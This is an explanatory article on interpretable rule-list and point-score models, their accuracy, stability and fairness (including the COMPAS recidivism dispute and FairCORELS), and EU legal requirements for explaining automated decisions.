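Sometimes no short rule set comes close to a good complex model. Suppose a loan defaults whenever at least 6 of 11 warning signs are present. To express this as rules joined by "or", each rule must require six particular signs, because a rule that required only five would also match a borrower with just those five. There are 462 ways to choose six signs from 11, so the rule set needs 462 rules with six conditions each, or 2,772 conditions in total. A point score can express the same relationship in one line by giving one point for each warning sign and predicting default at 6 or more.

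*MLIC* (2018), which introduces a method for learning logical rules, notes a similar limit for formulas that join groups of "or" conditions with "and". These formulas can express any yes-or-no pattern, but some patterns require extremely long formulas.

A shorter rule set can approximate the pattern with fewer signs. The table assumes that each sign is present half the time, independently of the others.

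| Predict default if at least | Rules needed | Conditions per rule | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 chosen sign is present | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 of 7 | 35 | 4 | 81% |
| 5 of 9 | 126 | 5 | 88% |
| 6 of 11 | 462 | 6 | 100% |

Other rule sets of the same size might do somewhat better, but the pattern clearly differs from the Florida data, where accuracy levelled off after a few rules. Here, each gain of 6 or 7 points takes about three to four times as many rules, and the largest gain comes last. A reader who saw only the first three rows might wrongly conclude that the outcome was mostly noise. Comparing the list with a different kind of model, such as logistic regression, would reveal the mistake.

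A rule that counts conditions also works for the 20 people. "Re-arrested if at least two of P, Y and not J hold" makes 2 mistakes, as few as the best rule list. Without counting, the same classifier would need three separate rules, "P and Y", "P and not J" and "Y and not J".

Point scores are fairly easy to trace. Any six of a borrower's warning signs are enough to explain a prediction of default, and removing one sign lowers the total by one. But the reader has to check all 11 signs to work out the total, whereas a rule list may settle a case at its first rule.

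Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, tested scores of this kind on four financial datasets. They started with an equation that multiplies powers of the features, then removed the features with the smallest powers. In their loan example, this reduced 42 features to 7. They turned each remaining feature into a yes-or-no condition, such as "above the median", and either counted the conditions or gave them points in proportion to their original powers. For example, powers of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 became 5, 3 and 1 points.

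Removing features barely reduced predictive performance. The simplified models generally diverged from the original equation before their predictive performance dropped, as expected if many different models are about equally good. People also found the simpler versions easier to read, although finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different formats.

### Smooth effects, images and text

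Rules divide numbers at fixed points, so they can only approximate a risk that changes gradually. In their 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues cite a result from approximation theory that *N* steps can follow a continuous curve ranging from *m* to *M* with an error of at most (*M* − *m*)/2*N*. If risk ranges from 10% to 90%, four steps can keep the error within 10 percentage points, and eight within 5. Halving the error can take twice as many steps with one feature, four times as many with two, and eight times as many with three.

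Predicting a class is often easier, because the model only has to find the boundary between classes. If default becomes the more likely outcome above a certain level of debt, one condition on debt is enough. It is harder when the boundary depends on two numbers together. Suppose borrowers default whenever their debt exceeds their savings, and both are spread evenly and independently between $0 and $30,000. The condition "debt greater than savings" is right for every borrower, but the best single rule that sets one fixed limit on each amount is "debt over $10,000 and savings under $20,000, so default", which is right for 83%. Two such rules can reach 90%, four can reach 94%, and 99% takes about 25.

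This tradeoff may be acceptable for two features, but images are much harder. A rule set would need 676 rules to find a particular 3 by 3 pixel pattern anywhere in a small 28 by 28 image, one for each position, with nine conditions each. Any change in the pattern's size or brightness would require more rules. Text is also hard. A rule can check for the word "refund", but the meaning of a sentence also depends on word order, and people can phrase the same request in many ways.

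A neural network could turn an image into features that people understand, such as "mass in the left lung", and a short rule list could then use those features. People could read the rules, but they couldn't check how the network decided there was a mass.

### Getting more accuracy from each rule

Another way to keep a rule set small is to allow more complicated conditions. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions that compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, such as "debt minus savings is greater than 0". Such a condition is called *oblique* because its boundary is slanted, whereas the boundary of a condition on one feature is parallel to an axis.

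LLTBoost builds a model one rule at a time. Each rule has a weight, and the prediction depends on the sum of the weights of the rules that match. To find a new rule, LLTBoost identifies which cases the current model predicts too high and which too low, then uses logistic regression to find a condition that separates the two groups. A penalty keeps the number of features in the condition small. After adding a rule, it recalculates all the weights.

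Behzadimanesh and colleagues measured a model's complexity by adding up its rules, its conditions and the features used in each condition. They then asked how complex a model had to be to reduce the prediction loss on new cases by 25%, 50% or 75%, compared with a model that has no rules. These are some of the median results:

| Dataset | Loss reduced by | One feature per condition | LLTBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
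| Voice | 25% | 3 | 7 |
| Adult (income) | 25% | 28 | 7 |
| Iris flowers | 50% | 24 | 12 |
| House prices | 50% | 38 | 20 |
| Banknotes | 75% | 35 | 5 |
| Breast cancer | 75% | over 100 | 9 |

LLTBoost's advantage was largest for the most demanding target. It needed the least complexity on seven of the 14 datasets, and ordinary rule boosting did on one. On the other six, no method reached the target with a median complexity of 100 or less. For the 25% target, LLTBoost and ordinary rule boosting were much closer, and one simple condition was sometimes enough.

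Oblique conditions are harder to read, however. This is one from the model of Californian house prices:

```
0.52 × income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × bedrooms
    − latitude − 0.98 × longitude ≥ 84.02
```

The last two terms add up to more for Los Angeles and San Francisco than for inland Fresno, so they probably reflect distance from the coast. A reader has to work this out, and needs a calculator to apply the condition. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity measure mainly reflects how much memory a model takes up, not the effort of using it. They suggest limiting the weights to whole numbers in a range such as −5 to 5.

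Some combinations of features make sense to readers. In health survey data on diabetes, LLTBoost learned a condition on the ratio of weight to height that works like body mass index. The model became simpler, with about the same loss. An oblique condition is probably worth the extra effort when people in the field already use the combination.

Averaging several rules can also raise accuracy. *SIRUS*, by Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), selects rules that appear often in a random forest. On data from 887 Titanic passengers, it used seven rules. Each rule gives one survival rate to passengers who match it and another to those who don't, and the prediction is the average of all seven. This method reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a forest that needs about 10,000 operations per prediction.

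The average can be misleading as a probability. For a woman in second class with no family aboard and a £30 ticket, the average is 64%, although one of the rules covers women in first and second class, 95% of whom survived. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it measures only ranking.

Two rule sets of the same size can also differ a lot in accuracy. In *MOSS*, Brian Liu (2025) compares sets of nine rules learned from data on galaxies. SIRUS explained 74% of the variation in new cases, and RuleFit, which selects rules only for accuracy, explained 85%. But two of SIRUS's rules appeared across all five training sets, and none of RuleFit's did. The MOSS method, which balances accuracy with this consistency, explained 83% of the variation, and four of its rules appeared across all five.

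### Comparisons with the strongest models for tables

*TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) compares a new rule method of the same name with TabM, a strong neural network for tabular data, on 28 datasets. TT-Sparse trains small units that each take a few yes-or-no features as input and output yes or no. Because each unit has so few inputs, a program can list every possible combination of input values and convert the unit exactly into a short logical formula. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these formulas and single features.

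Soegeng and colleagues report that TT-Sparse is competitive with TabM and more accurate than earlier rule methods at lower complexity. One heart disease model reached an AUC of 0.91 with a complexity of 15. All three researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells products based on the method, so independent tests would be useful. The limit on inputs also matters for readability, because a unit that counted 11 equally important features would turn into the 462 combinations from the loan example.

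They treat a complexity of 50 as the limit of what people can understand and cite Lage and colleagues, but those experiments did not identify such a limit. A model with a complexity below 50 may therefore still be hard to inspect.

The strongest competitors now include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which TabProbe uses to find candidate rules but which can also make predictions directly. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the model outperformed the widely used boosted-tree programs XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, even after each was tuned for an hour. The benchmark was the developer's own and covered over 100 uses in fields such as healthcare and finance. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points, with average accuracies of about 85–88%, compared with 83–86% for boosted trees. It also says boosted trees may still be preferable for large,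 well-labelled datasets from a single field.

A 2-point gain in accuracy would mean 20 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, which could easily matter in lending or medicine. But the user would get a model that is very hard to check. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure inside TabPFN, but says researchers still understand little about how such models reach their predictions.

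These gains are over boosted trees, so they don't show how much less accurate a three-rule list would be than a foundation model. An analyst can measure that by running a foundation model on the same training and test cases and marking its accuracy as a horizontal line on the plot of accuracy against rule-set size. If the curve levels off just below the line, a short list loses little accuracy. If the gap is large, the analyst can try a point score or a few oblique conditions, which might close part of it, before turning to a black box.

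## What can an inspector find in a short rule list, and what stays hidden?

An inspector can read which features a rule list uses, where its cut-offs are and whom it flags. It takes data from outside the list to find out how often it is wrong about different groups, or whether it predicts the right outcome. The list that CORELS most often learned from the Florida data is a good test case:

```
if age 18–20 and male, then yes
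else if age 21–22 and 2–3 priors, then yes
else if more than 3 priors, then yes
else no
```

### Reading the recidivism list

The list uses age, sex and the number of prior offences. It doesn't use juvenile crimes, although CORELS could have chosen them. It doesn't use race either. Angelino and colleagues first ran CORELS with four racial categories among its features, which raised the number of candidates to about 189. None of the ten lists it learned used race, so Angelino and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

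Trying out people near the cut-offs brings up some odd results:

| Person | Prediction | Decided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man of 20, no priors | yes | first rule |
| Man of 21, 1 prior | no | default |
| Woman of 20, 3 priors | no | default |
| Woman of 21, 3 priors | yes | second rule |
| Anyone of 40, 3 priors | no | default |
| Anyone of 40, 4 priors | yes | third rule |

The list flags only the older of the two women, even though they have the same number of priors and the risk of a new charge generally falls with age. The first rule applies only to men, and the second starts at age 21. A rule for everyone aged 18 to 20 with 2 or 3 priors would flag the younger woman too, but to be included at λ = 0.005, it would have to prevent more than 31 mistakes among the 6,217 people in a training set. There were probably too few young women with several priors for that.

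The first rule also flags every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has a clean record, while women of that age are flagged only if they have more than 3 priors. A court might refuse to treat men and women differently in this way. Both problems are easy to find in a list of only three rules.

### What reading the rules doesn't show

A rule list that doesn't mention race can still affect racial groups differently. In the Florida data, Black defendants tended to be younger than white defendants and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. The rule about more than 3 priors is therefore likely to flag a larger share of Black defendants. Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS's lists had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants and missed more of the white defendants who were charged again. COMPAS showed almost the same pattern.

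These error rates don't show whether priors are only a proxy for race. An inspector could check whether, within each racial group, people with more than 3 priors are charged more often than people with 3 or fewer. If they are, the rule contains information beyond race, though its mistakes may still affect one group more.

Another problem is that the list predicts a new charge within two years, not a new offence. Suppose 40% of people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police catch half of them in one and a quarter in the other. Then 20% of people in the first neighbourhood have new charges and 10% in the second, although they reoffend at the same rate. Prior offences have the same weakness, because people in the first neighbourhood also build up a record faster. Testing the list on held-out cases wouldn't reveal this, since the same policing produced those records.

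A reader also can't tell from the rule list whether a missing feature was available to CORELS. Race and the seriousness of the current charge are both missing. Race was a candidate feature, but CORELS didn't select it. Angelino and colleagues removed the current charge beforehand because the records didn't consistently give the most serious charge for people booked on several charges. They also dropped 307 of the 7,214 people because of missing data. An inspector therefore needs the list of candidate features and a description of the data as well as the rules.

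### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It found that Black defendants who were not charged again were more likely than their white counterparts to have received medium or high scores, and that white defendants who were charged again were more likely than their Black counterparts to have received low scores. It also fitted a regression in which Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history.

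Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, rejected these claims using a different definition of fairness, by which a score should mean roughly the same risk whatever a person's race. Both sides can be right about the numbers, as this invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Charged again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and charged again | 35 | 14 |
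| Share of flagged people who were charged again | 70% | 70% |
| Share of people not charged again who were flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

Flagged people have the same risk in both groups, but innocent people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged. When groups have different rates of new charges, an imperfect classifier generally can't make all these measures equal across groups.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that secrecy is the more urgent problem. According to Northpointe's documents, a COMPAS score is a weighted sum in which each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to someone with no earlier record. If the documents were right, these scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they fell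 by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 up to 50 and 0.021 after that.

ProPublica's regression modeled the effect of age as a straight line. Since the Black defendants were younger on average, part of the effect of age could have appeared as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

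That conclusion is also an outsider's guess. Rudin and colleagues did not have the answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use, which may be related to race, and they acknowledge that only the designers could confirm their reconstruction. If COMPAS had been a published rule list, anyone could have seen how it used age, but the argument about error rates would have continued. Rudin and colleagues show that a model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

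Secrecy also makes mistakes in the data harder to challenge. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form and couldn't show that the error had changed his score. With the Florida list, anyone could check whether an error changes the prediction. If a clerk enters 4 priors instead of 3 for a 40-year-old, the prediction changes from no to yes, but entering 6 instead of 5 doesn't change it.

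Such errors can still occur with a readable model. Angelino and colleagues point out that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases, even though it is a published score with only nine factors.

### Lists that imitate another model

ProPublica's regression approximated a secret score, and an approximation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. The presence or absence of race in the approximation therefore doesn't prove whether the original model uses it.

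If a court uses the Florida list to make its predictions, those predictions don't use race as an input. If a company instead fits the same list to the outputs of a secret score, the list shows only that someone can approximate the score without race. A dishonest company could fit many such lists and publish the one that looks best. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which explanations of a black box made it look fairer than it was.

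An inspector should first check whether the list really makes the predictions, for example by applying it to past cases. If the list's prediction for someone differs from the recorded one, either the inputs were wrong or something else produced the recorded prediction.

### Adding a fairness constraint

Aïvodji and colleagues introduce FairCORELS, a method that searches for an accurate short rule list whose unfairness stays below a limit. The user chooses the limit and one of six measures of unfairness. One measure, *equalized odds*, adds the gap between two groups' true positive rates to the gap between their false positive rates. In the invented example, the classifier correctly flags 70% of the people in each group who are charged again, so the true positive rates are equal. The false positive rates differ by 22.5 percentage points, so the unfairness is 0.225.

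FairCORELS searches the way CORELS does, with one extra test. When it finds a list that scores better than any before, it accepts it only if the list's unfairness is within the limit. It doesn't drop a prefix for being unfair, because later rules might even out the error rates. It uses race only to measure unfairness during training, and the finished rules can't use it.

Aïvodji and colleagues give these examples for Black and white defendants in Florida. *Conditional use accuracy equality* is the gap between the groups in how often "yes" predictions are right, plus the same gap for "no" predictions.

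| Constraint | Accuracy | Unfairness without constraint | Unfairness with constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.1% | | |
| Equalized odds | 59.1% | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | 64.5% | 0.046 | 0.009 |

The constraints lowered accuracy by 9 and 3.6 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single list, not an average, so both are rough. Aïvodji and colleagues also stopped any search that grew beyond 4 million prefixes, so a better list within the same limit may exist. On census income data, requiring an example list to predict high incomes at similar rates for men and women lowered accuracy less, from 82.9% to 80.1%, and cut the gap between those rates from 9.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

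The equalized-odds list for Florida has faults of its own:

```
if no juvenile misdemeanours and 1 prior, then no
else if no juvenile crimes and age 26–45, then no
else if no juvenile crimes and no priors, then no
else yes
```

Among people without a juvenile record, the list predicts no new charge for a 30-year-old with 20 priors but predicts one for a 50-year-old with 2 priors. Few judges would accept both predictions. The unfairness score doesn't reveal this problem because it only compares averages between racial groups. So an inspector needs both to measure a list's error rates and to read its rules.

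### Would slightly different data give the same rules?

If a small change in the training data would produce different rules, a reader shouldn't draw strong conclusions from any one of them. Researchers often measure this stability by learning a list from each of several training sets and comparing every pair of lists. The *Dice-Sørensen index* is twice the number of rules that two lists share, divided by the total number of rules in both. Identical lists score 1, and a list of 3 rules and a list of 4 that have 3 rules in common score 6/7, or about 0.86.

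Angelino and colleagues print the lists that CORELS learned from ten training sets at several values of λ. Ignoring the order of the rules and treating equivalent lists as identical, the average index is as follows:

| Data | λ | Rules per list | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Florida | 0.01 | 2–3 | 0.67 |
| Florida | 0.005 | 3–4 | 0.93 |
| New York | 0.01 | 3 | 1.00 |
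| New York | 0.0025 | 6–10 | 0.81 |

In New York, the rules varied more when λ allowed longer lists, but in Florida, the lists of two or three rules were less stable than the longer ones. At λ = 0.01, five of the ten Florida lists flagged men with a juvenile record, and the other five flagged men aged 18 to 20. Only the first five would flag a 30-year-old man with a juvenile crime and one prior, and only the other five would flag a 19-year-old man with no record.

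These figures probably overstate how stable the lists are. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their people, so they differ much less than data from two different years or counties would.

SIRUS averages the predictions of several rules, which it selects for stability. It grows thousands of decision trees on random samples of the data and keeps the rules that appear in a large enough share of them. It allows only nine cut-offs for each numerical feature, which divide the cases into ten groups of about equal size. Without this limit, one tree might split at age 24.5 and another at 25, and the two rules would count as different. SIRUS then removes any rule that only repeats information from more frequent ones. It keeps adding trees until a second run on the same data would select about 95% of the same rules.

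Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with other methods on 19 public datasets, using the same cut-offs for every method when they measured stability. The table shows their results averaged across the datasets, with one dataset left out for Bayesian rule lists.

| Method | Rules | Stability | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Bayesian rule lists | 6 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| CBA | 30 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
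| CART | 9 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| RIPPER | 5 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Of the five methods in the table, SIRUS was the most stable and ranked cases best, but a reader has to average about 16 rules to get its prediction. Bayesian rule lists came fairly close in stability with about 6 rules, only one of which decides each case. RIPPER's lists were the shortest and least stable of the five. RuleFit and Node harvest, which the table leaves out, ranked cases slightly better than SIRUS but were much less stable. Bénard and colleagues didn't include CORELS in their comparison.

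Liu's MOSS, which balances stability with accuracy, also starts by recording how often each candidate rule appears in trees grown on resampled data. It then looks for the best-fitting set of rules whose frequencies add up to at least a chosen minimum. Suppose three rules appear in 90%, 85% and 80% of the trees, and the user wants two of them. SIRUS would take the first two, which total 175%. With a minimum of 170%, MOSS can take the first and third instead if they predict better. Repeating this with different minimums shows how much accuracy is lost with each gain in stability.

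Liu tested MOSS, with 15 rules per model, on about 30 datasets where the task was to predict a number. On 24 of them, its most stable recommended setting was about as stable as SIRUS and explained roughly a tenth more of the variation in new cases. Compared with FIRE, a method that selects rules for accuracy, MOSS explained 2% less of the variation but was nearly three times as stable. These results may not carry over to predicting classes such as re-arrest.

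Stability also doesn't show whether the data are accurate. If the police record offences unevenly in the same way every year, a method could learn the same misleading rule every time.

### Inspecting one list when others are equally accurate

The two-rule list that CORELS learned from age and priors alone was about as accurate as the three-rule one. An inspector might reasonably prefer it because it is shorter, doesn't use sex, and treats the 20-year-old and 21-year-old women with 3 priors alike. Both fall under its second rule, which covers everyone under 25 with 2 or 3 priors.

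CORELS couldn't have found this list in the main experiment, because the age groups didn't include "under 25". Someone who read only the three-rule list couldn't know that a simpler alternative existed.

A 19-year-old man with no priors gets a "yes" from the three-rule list and a "no" from the two-rule list. The three-rule list flags him because he is in fact male and under 21, but that doesn't explain why the court chose this list over one that would have cleared him. An objectionable feature is hard to defend when an equally accurate list doesn't use it.

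An inspector can measure how much the choice of model matters by comparing the predictions of several good ones. The six classifiers that make at most 3 mistakes all agree about 14 of the 20 people in the invented table and disagree about the other six. A court could treat predictions on which the classifiers agree as fairly settled and look more closely at the rest.

### Rule lists in practice

Courts in many countries use statistical risk scores for decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and probation, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020). Neither COMPAS, the score in the Florida dispute, nor the Public Safety Assessment is a rule list. Angelino et al. and Aïvodji et al. tested their rule lists on past records, not in a working court or bank. Angelino et al. state that they don't advocate using the particular lists they print.

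These studies can't show how common learned rule lists are in practice, since banks and hospitals don't have to publish the rules they use. A test on past records also doesn't show how often a judge would follow the list, or whether defendants would manage to correct mistakes in their data.

### What EU law requires of an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of credit. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score can itself count as such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to act.

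In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what information people must receive about automated decisions. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data are treated as the same.

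According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that assessed a person's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Telling them how different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this. Handing over only the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

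A lender with a short rule list could meet this standard fairly easily. It could tell an applicant that it refused them because they had 4 missed payments, and that it would have approved them with 3. Sending them all 172 rules of CBA's German credit classifier would probably count as merely handing over an algorithm. If a default rule refused the applicant, the lender would need a different explanation, since no written rule matched them. It could name the changes that would have made an approval rule match. A list that only imitates the lender's real model seems a poor fit for the ruling, because the lender didn't use that list to make the decision.

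A company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its model a trade secret. The CJEU held that the company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person and are based on the output of most types of high-risk AI system, including credit scoring. It can apply even if a human makes the final decision. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which this right depends, so the date may have changed.
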